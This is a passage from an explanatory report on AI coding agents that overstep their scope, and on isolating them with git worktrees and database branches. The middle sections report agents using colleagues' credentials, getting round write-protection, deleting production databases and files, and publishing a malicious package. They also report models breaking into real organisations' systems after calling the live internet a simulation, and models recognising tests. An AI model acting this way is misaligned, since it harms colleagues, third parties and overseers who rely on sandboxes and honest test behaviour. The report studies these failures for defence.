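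The researchers tested these differences using only the scenarios in which the two versions gave different verdicts. GLM-4.6 had 13 such scenarios, and in all of them the agent overstepped only when the block was missing. If the block had no effect, each verdict would be equally likely to change in either direction, and the chance of all 13 changing the same way would be 2 × (1/2)¹³, or about 0.00024.

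The result suggests that agents are much better at obeying a written boundary than at inferring one. If a test's request lists what the agent may touch, the test measures whether the agent follows a list. Users who ask for a tidy-up don't normally include one, so such a test will make agents look safer than they are.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In the 500-scenario set, where the other four features also varied, GLM-4.6 in Claude Code was overeager in 14.4% of scenarios with no stated boundary and 12.2% with a hint in the project's README file. With an explicit list of what was out of scope, the rate was only 2.6 points lower than with no stated boundary, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.78). Qu and colleagues accept that their 76 hand-picked scenarios give an upper bound. When they repeated the MiniMax test without the block on a second set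 of generated variants, the rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

The larger set also shows that agents overstepped a stated boundary in more than one run in ten. A sentence about scope takes almost no effort to write, and the paired experiment gives a good reason to include one. But relying on that sentence as the only protection for a colleague's data would be unwise.

### Continuation audits

A folder with five files doesn't look much like a real project, and capable models often recognise a test and behave differently in it. Developers can avoid this problem by monitoring how their own staff use their models, but outside researchers can't access that traffic, and nobody monitors many open-weight models this way. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) therefore starts from real coding sessions.

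In a study published in November 2026, Lim and Neo took 100 sessions, covering 41 repositories, from a public collection of people's work with coding agents. A language model chose a natural point at which to cut each session. A second model, the auditor, read everything before the cut and continued the conversation for up to three exchanges. It wrote the user's messages and invented the tools' output, steering gently towards a situation in which the agent might overstep. The model under test supplied the agent's side, and judge models scored only what came after the cut. Testing three models in three situations on each of the 100 sessions gave 900 audits.

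To test realism, a judge compared transcripts with a separate set of real sessions and picked the more realistic of each pair. It picked the audits 42% of the time and the untouched sessions they started from 43% of the time. It picked audits that the auditor invented from scratch only 29% of the time. No model in the 900 audits said it was being tested, though a scanner was unsure about five of them.

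In the situation closest to ownership, the agent has to push code and open a pull request, but the server rejects the user's credential, and a nearby file contains a valid one belonging to a named colleague. The models used the colleague's credential in between 1 and 6 of 100 audits, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so most often. In one run its reasoning included "switching accounts might be risky. Let me just try switching accounts." It opened the pull request in the colleague's name, and when the simulated user objected, it switched to her account again to close it. The agent had the account owner's name in front of it, so it didn't lack evidence about ownership.

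In another situation the user only asked questions, such as why a piece of code was slow. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, changed files anyway in 31 of 100 audits, compared with 15 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. In the third situation, a file that the task required was write-protected, and all three models usually got round the protection. Treating the protection as a mistake could be reasonable, since a read-only file may just have the wrong setting. When the project's instructions said that such files were off limits, Kimi K3 got round the protection less often and the other two models stopped doing so entirely. As in the paired experiment on scope, written boundaries helped a great deal, but they helped some models more than others.

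Most of the overstepping was mild. On a scale from 1 to 10, the three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven in ten audits scored 1. The credential rates are probably lower than the rate at which agents would use a colleague's credential once they saw it, because in some audits the agent never ran a command that would have revealed it. Models from the same family as DeepSeek V4 Pro did all the auditing and judging. None of the three situations involved deleting a colleague's work, so the study offers only indirect evidence about that.

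### Anthropic's evaluations of destructive actions

Anthropic has internal traffic that independent researchers lack. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, reports a few dozen significant incidents during the company's own use of the model, nearly all with earlier versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model did so in a way that shut down all users' similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful about this. The researcher had specified one evaluation and warned of the danger, so a missing statement of scope can't explain what happened.

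Anthropic's automated tests hadn't revealed how severe such incidents could be, because they don't imitate long sessions on networked computers well. The company therefore built two new evaluations. In the first, the model takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects. It is under time pressure and can't consult anyone. Another model simulates the results of its commands. A grader marks a run as destructive if, for example, the model disrupts other users or services, and as ineffective if it gives up without looking for a safe alternative. Scoring both matters because a model could avoid all destruction by refusing to work. The final version of Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3% of runs and ineffective in another 0.5%, the lowest rates among the models Anthropic tested. OpenAI also scores its Codex models on destructive actions.

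The second evaluation starts from real Claude Code sessions at Anthropic in which a model had done something destructive without explicit permission, such as forcing a git operation, deleting files or killing jobs. Anthropic cut each session just before the destructive action and had both Mythos Preview and the older Opus 4.6 generate the next step. Mythos Preview was less destructive, and both models made the destructive choice less than half the time. The size of the gap depended heavily on which model's sessions were used, as expected, because selecting sessions in which a model misbehaved biases the comparison against that model. The result supports a ranking of the two models but provides little evidence of how often either would delete something in ordinary use.

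Anthropic also examined the models' internal activations during overeager or deceptive actions. It found that representations associated with rule violation and security risk were regularly active, even when the model's written reasoning didn't clearly show them. An internal representation isn't the same as a considered judgement, and Anthropic examined cases it already knew to be bad. Still, the finding is evidence that these agents don't merely fail to work out what belongs to whom. If a model already represents an action as off limits and takes it anyway, better labels on files won't be enough, and training would have to discourage the action.

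The results for later models are mostly encouraging, but they don't come from one consistent set of tests. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 took reckless and destructive actions substantially less often than Opus 4.7. In June, it judged Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview on its tests of behaviour and reported that the model still sometimes took destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) describes that model as "much less likely" than recent ones to take hard-to-reverse actions. By then the company had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents to its tests.

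The newest models in the series are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model that Anthropic released on 9 November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5. Both versions were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were in a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model recognising tests better, the problem that led Lim and Neo to start from real sessions.

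### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote on X that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor and used one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models. While working on a task in the staging environment, it deleted a storage volume, the virtual disk on which a service keeps its data. The volume held both the production data and the backups. The deletion took nine seconds and required no human confirmation. Qu and colleagues cite the case as evidence that overeager actions already cause real harm, along with a 2025 case in which an agent from the software company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records.

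The agent apparently guessed that a volume it came across during staging work held only staging data. Of the three questions about ownership, it had some evidence on whether the task covered the volume and very little on who else used it. Even a good guess would not have justified the deletion, because when L is a company's entire database and its backups, p would have to be close to zero for deleting to be better than asking under the inequality above.

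The infrastructure made the guess much more dangerous. The label "staging" implied a separation that didn't exist in the storage. A person or a faulty script with the same access could have made the same mistake. Backups on the same volume protect against a bad edit, but not the loss of the volume.

Companies still need good infrastructure as models improve. Suppose an agent takes a destructive action in 0.3% of risky situations, the rate Anthropic measured for Mythos Preview. Over 250 such situations, the chance of at least one destructive action is 1 − 0.997²⁵⁰, or about 53%. Anthropic designed its scenarios to be tempting, so 250 of them may correspond to a great deal of ordinary work, but a company that runs many agents all day would eventually reach that number. The loss at PocketOS began with the agent's guess, but the storage design let a mistake in staging destroy production data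 and its backups. The company could have changed that design without waiting for a better model.

Crane's account is good evidence that the database was deleted but weaker evidence about whose fault it was. Crane founded the company that suffered the loss, and so had an interest in how people divided the blame between the agent and the company's own set-up.

A report from July 2026 describes a similar confusion, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test database. Other reports describe GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, deleting files. OpenAI acknowledges "cases where the model went beyond the user's authorization to keep a task running" in its system card for GPT-5.6, which Lim and Neo quote. In OpenAI's example, the model copied access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job that the user had only asked it to keep alive. This doesn't confirm the reports of deleted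 files, but it is a related error, because the agent treated permission to pursue a goal as permission for every step that might lead to it.

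## Effects on third parties and live services

A *third party* is someone whom an agent's actions affect but who neither set the task nor shares the project, such as a customer of the online shop, a company whose service the shop uses, or a volunteer who maintains a library that the shop's code depends on. Colleagues who notice that an agent has erased their work can complain to whoever started it, but third parties usually don't know about the agent. They therefore can't tell it what to leave alone, and the agent may never learn how its actions harmed them.

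### Load, messages, publications and records

An agent can slow a service down for its other users simply by calling it too often. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, a service that can handle μ requests a second and receives λ takes, on average,

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

seconds to answer each one. Suppose the shop looks up tax rates from an outside company whose service can handle 100 requests a second, and other customers already send 80. Each answer takes 50 milliseconds. If the agent runs a test script that sends another 15 a second, everyone's answers take 200 milliseconds. Against a private copy of the service, the same script would get its answers in about 12 milliseconds, and the agent would see nothing wrong with it.

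Agents' messages take up people's time. In December 2025, agents in AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, received the goal "Do random acts of kindness." Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, traced an unwanted thank-you email to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, back to the experiment. According to AI Village's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *F*** You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers. They switched to consent-based approaches after some recipients complained. Rich Hickey, in *Thanks AI!*, published a similar email he had received as the creator of the Clojure language, with a sarcastic reply. The goal was harmless and the agents roughly followed it, but nothing in it made them consider the recipients' time.

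Agents can also send messages while running a real business. Willison describes an agent that ran a café. When it made a mistake, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change orders. It also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police had to send the application back.

Publishing code can take up strangers' time, even when the code is good. In February 2026, an account that was apparently an autonomous agent sent a pull request to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) recounts that Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed it, and that the account then published a blog post attacking him. The pull request was meant to fix an issue labeled "Good first issue", which the project uses to bring in new human contributors. Shambaugh is a volunteer, according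 to Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. An outsider can't be sure how much of this the agent did without a person's prompting, but the burden on maintainers is the same either way. If a thousand agents each sent one pull request that took ten minutes to review, the maintainers would need 167 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work.

An agent can also change records that customers rely on. If the agent in the tax example "corrects" past orders in the live database, customers' invoices may no longer match what they paid. When a company loses its own data, as PocketOS did, its customers can be hurt in the same way.

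### Why a container gives no signal

The third parties an agent could harm don't exist in a training container. The copy of the tax service has no other users, a test mail server doesn't deliver its messages to anyone, and the customers are invented rows in a table. An agent that sends 500 emails on the way to a correct patch still receives a reward of 1, just like the agent that emptied the orders table. A penalty for harming outsiders would not change the reward, because no outsiders are harmed.

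Connecting training to real services would let agents learn from people's objections, but it would also expose strangers to partly trained models. If one in a thousand of Amazon's 3.1 million containers had sent a single message to a real person, 3,100 people would have received one. Isolation prevents this, but it leaves the agent with no experience of people who can object, whereas AI Village's agents changed course because their recipients complained.

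An agent trained this way might also learn that the strangers it seems to encounter are usually simulated. This matters most when the agent reaches real people while its instructions describe a closed exercise, as happened in several of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations.

### Anthropic's review of its evaluations

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic responded by searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for runs in which Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs and describes three incidents, across six runs, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

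The first search missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, dating from January, and then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations unrelated to security. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Using Claude was probably unavoidable at that scale, but Claude may share some blind spots with the models under review.

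All four incidents came from exercises that an outside partner, Irregular, had built. The model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look and stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI removed it within the hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it, and the model then accessed a security company's live database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's systems. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target, and in at least one run it read users' data and deleted an account. In the fourth incident, an early version of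 Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information. When Anthropic published its July account, it had reached two of the three organisations then known to be affected, and neither had noticed the activity.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, so the problem is not confined to one company's configuration error.

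Most of what is public about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people judge them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is separate and covers how much AI speeds up the company's research.

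### Whether the models took the other side to be real

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to a harness and operational failure than to an alignment failure (a failure of the model's own conduct). The models had called the real internet a simulation in their reasoning, and Anthropic took this as evidence of what they believed. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. Its new assessment identified two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness.

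The best-known evidence comes from an incident involving Mythos 5. Researchers showed each tool output from the incident, by itself, to a separate instance of the same model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. These instances called 79% of the outputs real. During the incident, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in its reasoning for only three actions (1%). It described the output as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

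*A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) and other press accounts repeated the 79% and 1% figures, which match Anthropic's own text but don't measure quite the same thing. The separate instances were asked a direct question, while the original model was only asked to do its task, so some of its silence is weak evidence. The original model's prompt also falsely said that there was no internet, which gave it a reason to expect a simulation. The 72% is harder to explain away because it covers cases where the model did address the question, and it usually got the answer wrong.

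To get comparable answers, Anthropic also paused copies of the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 directly whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and to near zero by the time the model published the package, at around action 1,400. Throughout this time, the model had been gathering evidence that the internet was real.

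The model's answers also depended on who would read them. When researchers described a question as a private note, acknowledgements of possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered its estimate to 1 or 2% when asked why it was proceeding anyway. Even 5% was far too high to justify proceeding. By the rule for deletions, pL < c, an action with a 5% chance of harming somebody is worth taking only if the harm is less than twenty times as bad as stopping. Here the possible harm was malicious software on strangers' machines, while stopping would have left one exercise unsolved.

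Changing what the model wrote about whether its target was real did not necessarily change what it did. When researchers added signs that the network was real just before the decision to publish, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took the harmful path in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. A single line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing by its original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

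Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, which shows that an agent can know the people it affects are real and still harm them if it assumes that somebody has given permission. Asked during the attack whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also said that it had authorisation, usually supposing that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. In replays, it continued to interact with the real site about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company was years old barely changed this (67%). A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

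The internal research model tested whether its internet was real but concluded that it was in a complete replica. Separate instances judged 66% of its evidence to be real, compared with 31% in its own reasoning at the time. The model later recognised a real company's name and stopped. In July, Anthropic described this as a hopeful sign about newer models. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop may have been luck.

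### Habits, false instructions and the pressure to finish

Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards concluding that they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. Suppose a model starts with odds of 999 to 1 that its setting is simulated, and each independent observation is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After six observations, a simulation would still be more likely, but after seven, the real internet would be. An agent that has seen hundreds of such observations therefore can't use its starting odds to justify concluding that it is in a simulation. This reasoning fails if the agent supposes that it is in a perfect replica, because a replica would produce the same observations as the real internet, so they couldn't be evidence against it.

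In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that a website or application was fake. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. The model was right that the website was fake, but wrong to conclude that this excused the payment. In the group of computer-use tasks where such excuses were most common, the rate fell during training from 0.65% to 0.14%, which suggests that the rewards weren't reinforcing them. Late in training, the newer Opus 5 had a higher rate, 0.21%, but it behaved better in tests that imitated the incidents. Across 150 simulated runs with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The habit may have contributed, but it doesn't explain why Mythos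 5 was so much worse.

The evaluators' instructions clearly contributed to the incidents. They were wrong about the internet and didn't specify which systems were in scope, and Anthropic thought in July that a clear statement of scope would probably have prevented the incidents. The early Opus 4.6 was even less to blame. When its target became unreachable, it tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented this, and it tried seven more times. Bad instructions don't explain the differences between models, though. When researchers gave several models the Mythos 5 transcript up to the point where it committed to its plan, with the same false prompt, Opus 5 declined to continue every time and Mythos 5 only about 23% of the time. This ranking isn't stable, since Opus 5 almost never declined at the corresponding point in the research model's transcript.

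The pressure to finish the task has the most experimental support. When researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three turns since. When the instructions included a command for giving up without a penalty, the research model always abandoned the exercise within four turns of finding its target gone. In a simulation Anthropic built, none of its production models attacked an unrelated company, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in environments that reward cheating carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

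Anthropic had early versions of training environments in which a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible and only accepting failure is rewarded. It left them out of the final Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now calls this a mistake. In a later comparison, researchers continued training from the same intermediate version of Mythos 5 with more of these and similar environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the intermediate version averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with the extra environments about 2.8.

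These environments teach an agent to stop when it meets a legitimate obstacle. The AI Village agents met no obstacle. They had a task they could complete and a working email account, so this result gives little reason to expect that the same training would have kept them from emailing hundreds of strangers.

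## Separate working directories with git worktrees

An agent can't erase a colleague's uncommitted edits with `git reset --hard` if they work in different directories. The same holds for several agents working for one person. In *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, a post on the code editor Cursor's forum, James_Prejsnar reported that parallel agents had overwritten uncommitted work in a directory they shared. Cursor's reply suggested places to look for surviving copies. The `git worktree` command can give each agent its own directory.

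### How a worktree works

A repository normally has one working tree, which contains a hidden `.git` folder that holds every commit, branch and setting. The command `git worktree add` creates another working tree in a new directory and attaches it to the same `.git` folder. Git's manual calls the original the main worktree and each additional one a linked worktree.

Each worktree has its own files, staging area and HEAD. The staging area, also called the index, holds the changes selected for the next commit. HEAD is git's record of which branch or commit is checked out. A linked worktree contains a small text file named `.git` that points to a private subfolder of the main `.git` folder. Git keeps that worktree's HEAD and staging area in the subfolder and looks up nearly everything else in the main `.git` folder, which all the worktrees share. An agent's commit is therefore visible from every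 other worktree immediately, without a push.

The separate staging areas prevent a common accident in which one agent commits another's changes. In a shared directory, agent A may stage a half-finished tax fix just before agent B commits, and B's commit will include it.

By default, git also refuses to check out a branch that is already checked out in another worktree. Otherwise, a commit in one worktree would move the branch but leave the other worktree's files at the old version, and git would show changes there that reverse the commit.

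### A session with two agents

Suppose a developer wants one agent to fix the tax bug in the online shop and another to add gift cards. The developer first creates a worktree for each:

```
cd ~/shop
git worktree add -b fix-tax ../shop-tax main
git worktree add -b gift-cards ../shop-gift main
```

Each `add` command creates a branch at the latest commit on `main` and a directory containing that version of the project. Agent A then works in its own directory:

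```
cd ~/shop-tax
python -m venv .venv
.venv/bin/pip install -r requirements.txt
# the agent edits tax.py
.venv/bin/python -m pytest
git commit -a -m "Fix tax on discounted orders"
```

Agent A has to install the shop's packages because a new worktree contains only the files that git tracks. Agent B does the same in `~/shop-gift`, at the same time if the developer likes. When both have committed, the developer combines the work and cleans up:

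```
cd ~/shop
git merge fix-tax
git merge --no-edit gift-cards
.venv/bin/python -m pytest
git worktree remove ../shop-tax
git worktree remove ../shop-gift
git branch -d fix-tax gift-cards
```

The first merge moves `main` forward to agent A's commit, and the second creates a new commit that joins the two lines of work. The developer runs the tests again because neither agent tested the combination. `git worktree remove` fails if the directory has modified or untracked files, unless the user adds `--force`. But it gives no warning before deleting files that the project tells git to ignore, such as a local settings file or a small test database.

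The merge takes place in the main worktree, where the user may have unfinished edits. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that creates a worktree for every task but still needs a lock for each repository. The lock lets only one of the assistant's tabs at a time switch branches, set the user's edits aside, merge and put the edits back.

### Clones and containers

A full clone is a second, independent copy of the repository, including its history. A container also isolates the programs that run in it. The table shows the usual setup for each.

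| | Worktree | Full clone | Container with its own clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files, staging area, checked-out branch | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Branches, stashes, git settings | Shared | Separate | Separate |
| Ports, running programs, system packages | Shared | Shared | Separate |

Suppose the shop's history takes 2 GB, its files 0.2 GB and its installed packages 1 GB. Five clones downloaded from the server would take 16 GB, while five worktrees sharing one history would take 8 GB, of which 5 GB is packages. pnpm, a package manager for JavaScript, can give each worktree its own package folder while keeping the contents in one store on disk. With a similar arrangement, the shop would need about 4 GB.

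A worktree still copies every tracked file, including those the agent never changes. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) presents this as a weakness for projects with large binary files and proposes a container that copies a file only when a branch first writes to it. For ordinary source code, the waste is small.

*Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents update tests, gives each task a worktree on the grounds that this is much lighter than a container per project and isolates the tasks equally well for its purposes. The paper describes the store that the worktrees share as read-only, which is true only until an agent commits. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) sets stricter requirements for agents that try several solutions in parallel, including capturing every change to the filesystem and managing the processes that each attempt starts. A worktree does neither, since an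 agent can install a package for the whole machine or leave a server running after git has removed the directory.

Worktrees are often enough to speed up independent work. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), four agents in separate worktrees finished 3.2 to 3.9 times as fast as one agent would have, although the researchers estimated the single agent's time by adding up the four agents' times.

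*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) tested whether telling agents to stay out of each other's files works as well as giving each agent its own worktree. On Commit0-Lite, a set of coding tasks with an explicit file structure, a single agent scored 53.1%, several agents sharing a directory with instructions not to interfere scored 56.1%, and agents in worktrees scored 59.1%. On PaperBench, where the agents had to work out the file structure themselves, the shared directory did worse than a single agent (55.5% against 57.2%), while worktrees reached 63.3%. The instructions seem to have helped only when it was clear in advance which agent would need which file.

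### What stays shared

A repository's worktrees share its branch names. Suppose agent A has finished `fix-tax` and removed its worktree, but nobody has merged the branch. Agent B starts another tax task and runs `git worktree add -B fix-tax`. The `-B` option resets an existing branch of that name, so `fix-tax` now points to B's starting commit and no branch contains A's work. With lower-case `-b`, the command would have failed because the branch already existed.

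Worktrees also share the repository's stashes. `git stash` sets uncommitted changes aside, and `git stash pop` brings back the most recent set. If agent A stashes its tax fix, agent B stashes its gift cards a minute later, and A then runs `git stash pop`, B's gift-card code appears in A's directory. JetBrains says its coding agent Junie uses the shared stash to move a user's unfinished changes from one worktree to another.

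Worktrees also share Git's settings unless someone turns on an option to keep them separate. If an agent sets its own name as the author in one worktree, the developer's next commit in another will also have that name, which makes the history even less useful as evidence of who did what.

Agents in separate worktrees still share the rest of the machine, including its network ports. If both agents try to start the shop's test server on port 8000, the second server can't start. Agent B's tests may then connect to A's server, so B ends up trying to debug missing gift cards while testing A's code, which never had them.

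A shared local database produces equally misleading results:

| Step | Agent A's tests | Agent B's tests | Rows in `orders` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty the table, add 3 orders | | 3 |
| 2 | | Add 2 orders with gift cards | 5 |
| 3 | Expect 3 orders, find 5 and fail | | 5 |

Agent A sees a failure and may start changing its code, even though the code may be correct. Giving each agent its own copy of the database avoids the problem.

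Shared caches cause trouble when an agent treats them as its own. If worktrees share one package store, an agent that adds a debugging line to an installed library can change that library for all of them. Shared credentials can also cause trouble. If both agents use the same key for the tax service and A's load test uses up the hourly quota, the service will reject B's requests too.

### Worktrees in current coding tools

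Claude Code creates a worktree when the user starts it with `--worktree`, according to Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees*. In September 2026 its desktop app gave every new session one automatically. Users can also give each subagent, a helper agent that a session starts, its own worktree. A new worktree starts by default from the main branch on the server, so the agent sees none of the user's unpushed commits or unfinished edits and may duplicate or contradict them. *KISS Sorcar* instead copies the user's uncommitted changes into the new worktree, but it works directly in the user's files if the project isn't in a usable git repository.

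The Codex app lets the user run each task in the current directory, a worktree or the cloud, according to OpenAI's *Codex app features*. OpenAI's *Worktrees* explains that the agent normally works in a "detached HEAD", meaning its worktree is on a commit but not on a branch, which avoids clashes over branch names. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, has a `-w` option that gives each run its own worktree and branch, and asks before discarding unfinished work.

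Convenience features can undo some of the separation. A project can list ignored files, such as the `.env` file that holds passwords and database addresses, for Claude Code to copy into every new worktree. Code in every worktree then uses the same database. Claude Code also shares permissions between worktrees. If a user tells it not to ask again about a command in one worktree, the approval applies in the main worktree and all the others, and it remains after the first worktree is deleted. A user may approve a clean-up command because one worktree is disposable, without realizing that the approval also applies in the main worktree.

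Claude Code tries to keep an agent inside its worktree. It blocks its own tools from editing files in the main worktree, and it blocks commands that run there, redirect git there, or use git in a way it can't verify. Anthropic states that none of these checks tracks which files a shell command writes, so a `cp` into the main worktree isn't blocked.

Roosevelt, a developer who ran several agents in worktrees while editing in the main one, lost work after this sort of leak. Agents' stray files turned up in the main worktree, and when Roosevelt ran `git checkout -- .` to clear them, the command wiped out Roosevelt's own edits. Roosevelt's post calls those edits staged, which is probably a slip, because the command restores files from the staging area and so discards only unstaged edits.

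### The 48,000-file deletion

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports the claim as an allegation.

According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked the agent for eleven repairs to software that analyses stock-option data and told it to work on copies. Ten went smoothly. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test copy of the project, called a mirror, which contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that looks ordinary but points to another location on the disk, and these pointed to the live files.

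The agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror. Volný.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the script was meant to avoid following symbolic links, another kind of pointer to a file or folder, but this safeguard did not cover junctions. The script removed 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 were in the mirror. It also deleted the folders in which git keeps commits and branches. Git could still list 7,221 file names but no longer had their contents.

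None of these reports mentions a git worktree, and their descriptions suggest an ordinary copy of the folder. A worktree would have offered little protection anyway. It can contain links to outside folders like any other directory, and developers may add them to avoid copying large data or package folders. Losing the main `.git` folder would also have left every linked worktree without its history, whereas a separate clone would have kept its own.

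Claude Code once had a similar fault. Before version 2.1.205, removing a worktree on Windows could delete a folder outside it if a subdirectory of the worktree contained a link to that folder. Claude Code now deletes only the link. The fix covers only Claude Code's own removal procedure, not scripts that an agent writes.

### Conflicts left for the merge

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) points out that giving each agent its own worktree postpones the difficulty until somebody has to merge the branches. Agents that can't see each other's work may edit the same lines or make incompatible choices about a function they both use, and the longer they work apart, the more such choices can accumulate. *Claim Plane* (2026) similarly notes that worktrees separate files but don't establish that two planned changes are compatible. Course material from Anthropic advises engineers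 to use separate worktrees for tasks that touch different files and to run tasks that share files one after another. This avoids most edits to the same lines, but the tax fix and the gift cards could be in different files and still be inconsistent about whether a gift card reduces the taxable amount.

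## Database branches, snapshots and actions that cannot be undone

In the tax example, a separate worktree would not stop the agent from emptying the staging database's orders table, so the agent needs a copy of the database that it can alter or wreck without affecting anyone else. Full copies of a large database are slow and expensive to make, so several companies offer *database branches*, which are writable copies that share the original's data and store only what changes, a technique called *copy-on-write*. A *snapshot* is a read-only saved state of the data, from which a user can restore the database or start a branch. Unlike the fixed view that snapshot isolation gives a single transaction, a branch persists after the program disconnects, and many can exist side by side.

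### Branching from a point in the write log

Neon, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, builds its branches on the write-ahead log. PostgreSQL records every change in this log before updating its data files, so that it can recover after a crash. Neon redesigned the storage around the log, treating the database as a journal of transactions instead of a fixed set of files.

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) explains how Neon creates a branch. The server that runs queries sends its log to separate storage servers. These can rebuild any page (a fixed-size unit holding some of a table's rows) as it stood at any position in the log, by replaying the records up to that position. To create a branch, Neon marks a position in the original's log and starts a second log from there, without copying any pages. The accompanying table follows the total of one order.

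| Event | Log position | Total on the original | Total on the branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer places the order | 4,900 | $50 | |
| The agent creates a branch | 5,000 | $50 | $50 |
| A colleague edits the order on the original | 5,100 | $60 | $50 |
| The agent edits the order on its branch | 5,100 in the branch's own log | $60 | $55 |

When the agent reads a page that it hasn't changed, the storage servers rebuild the page from the original's log and stop at position 5,000, so the colleague's edit doesn't appear. If the agent has changed the page, the servers also replay the branch's own records. Discarding the branch deletes its log, and the original needs no repair. Neon's *Instantly copy TB size datasets* links to a demonstration in which a visitor copies a 1 TB database, alters some records and reverts them in under a minute.

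Branching reduces copying, but reading a page that isn't in memory can require replaying a long chain of log records, and the storage servers must keep old log records for as long as any branch depends on them. Neon's *The building blocks* describes how each branch also gets its own computing power. This keeps a heavy query on one branch from slowing down the others, but it means that a branch requires more than an entry in a log.

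### Block copies and versioned tables

Xata, another PostgreSQL host, branches the storage volume beneath the database. The volume consists of numbered blocks, and an index records where each block is. A new branch gets its own PostgreSQL server and a copy of the index, which points to the same blocks as the original's. When either side writes to a block, the system stores the new version elsewhere and updates only that side's index. PostgreSQL needs no modification, because the volume behaves like an ordinary disk. But the storage system has no record of which rows a block holds, so it can't list the rows on which two branches differ.

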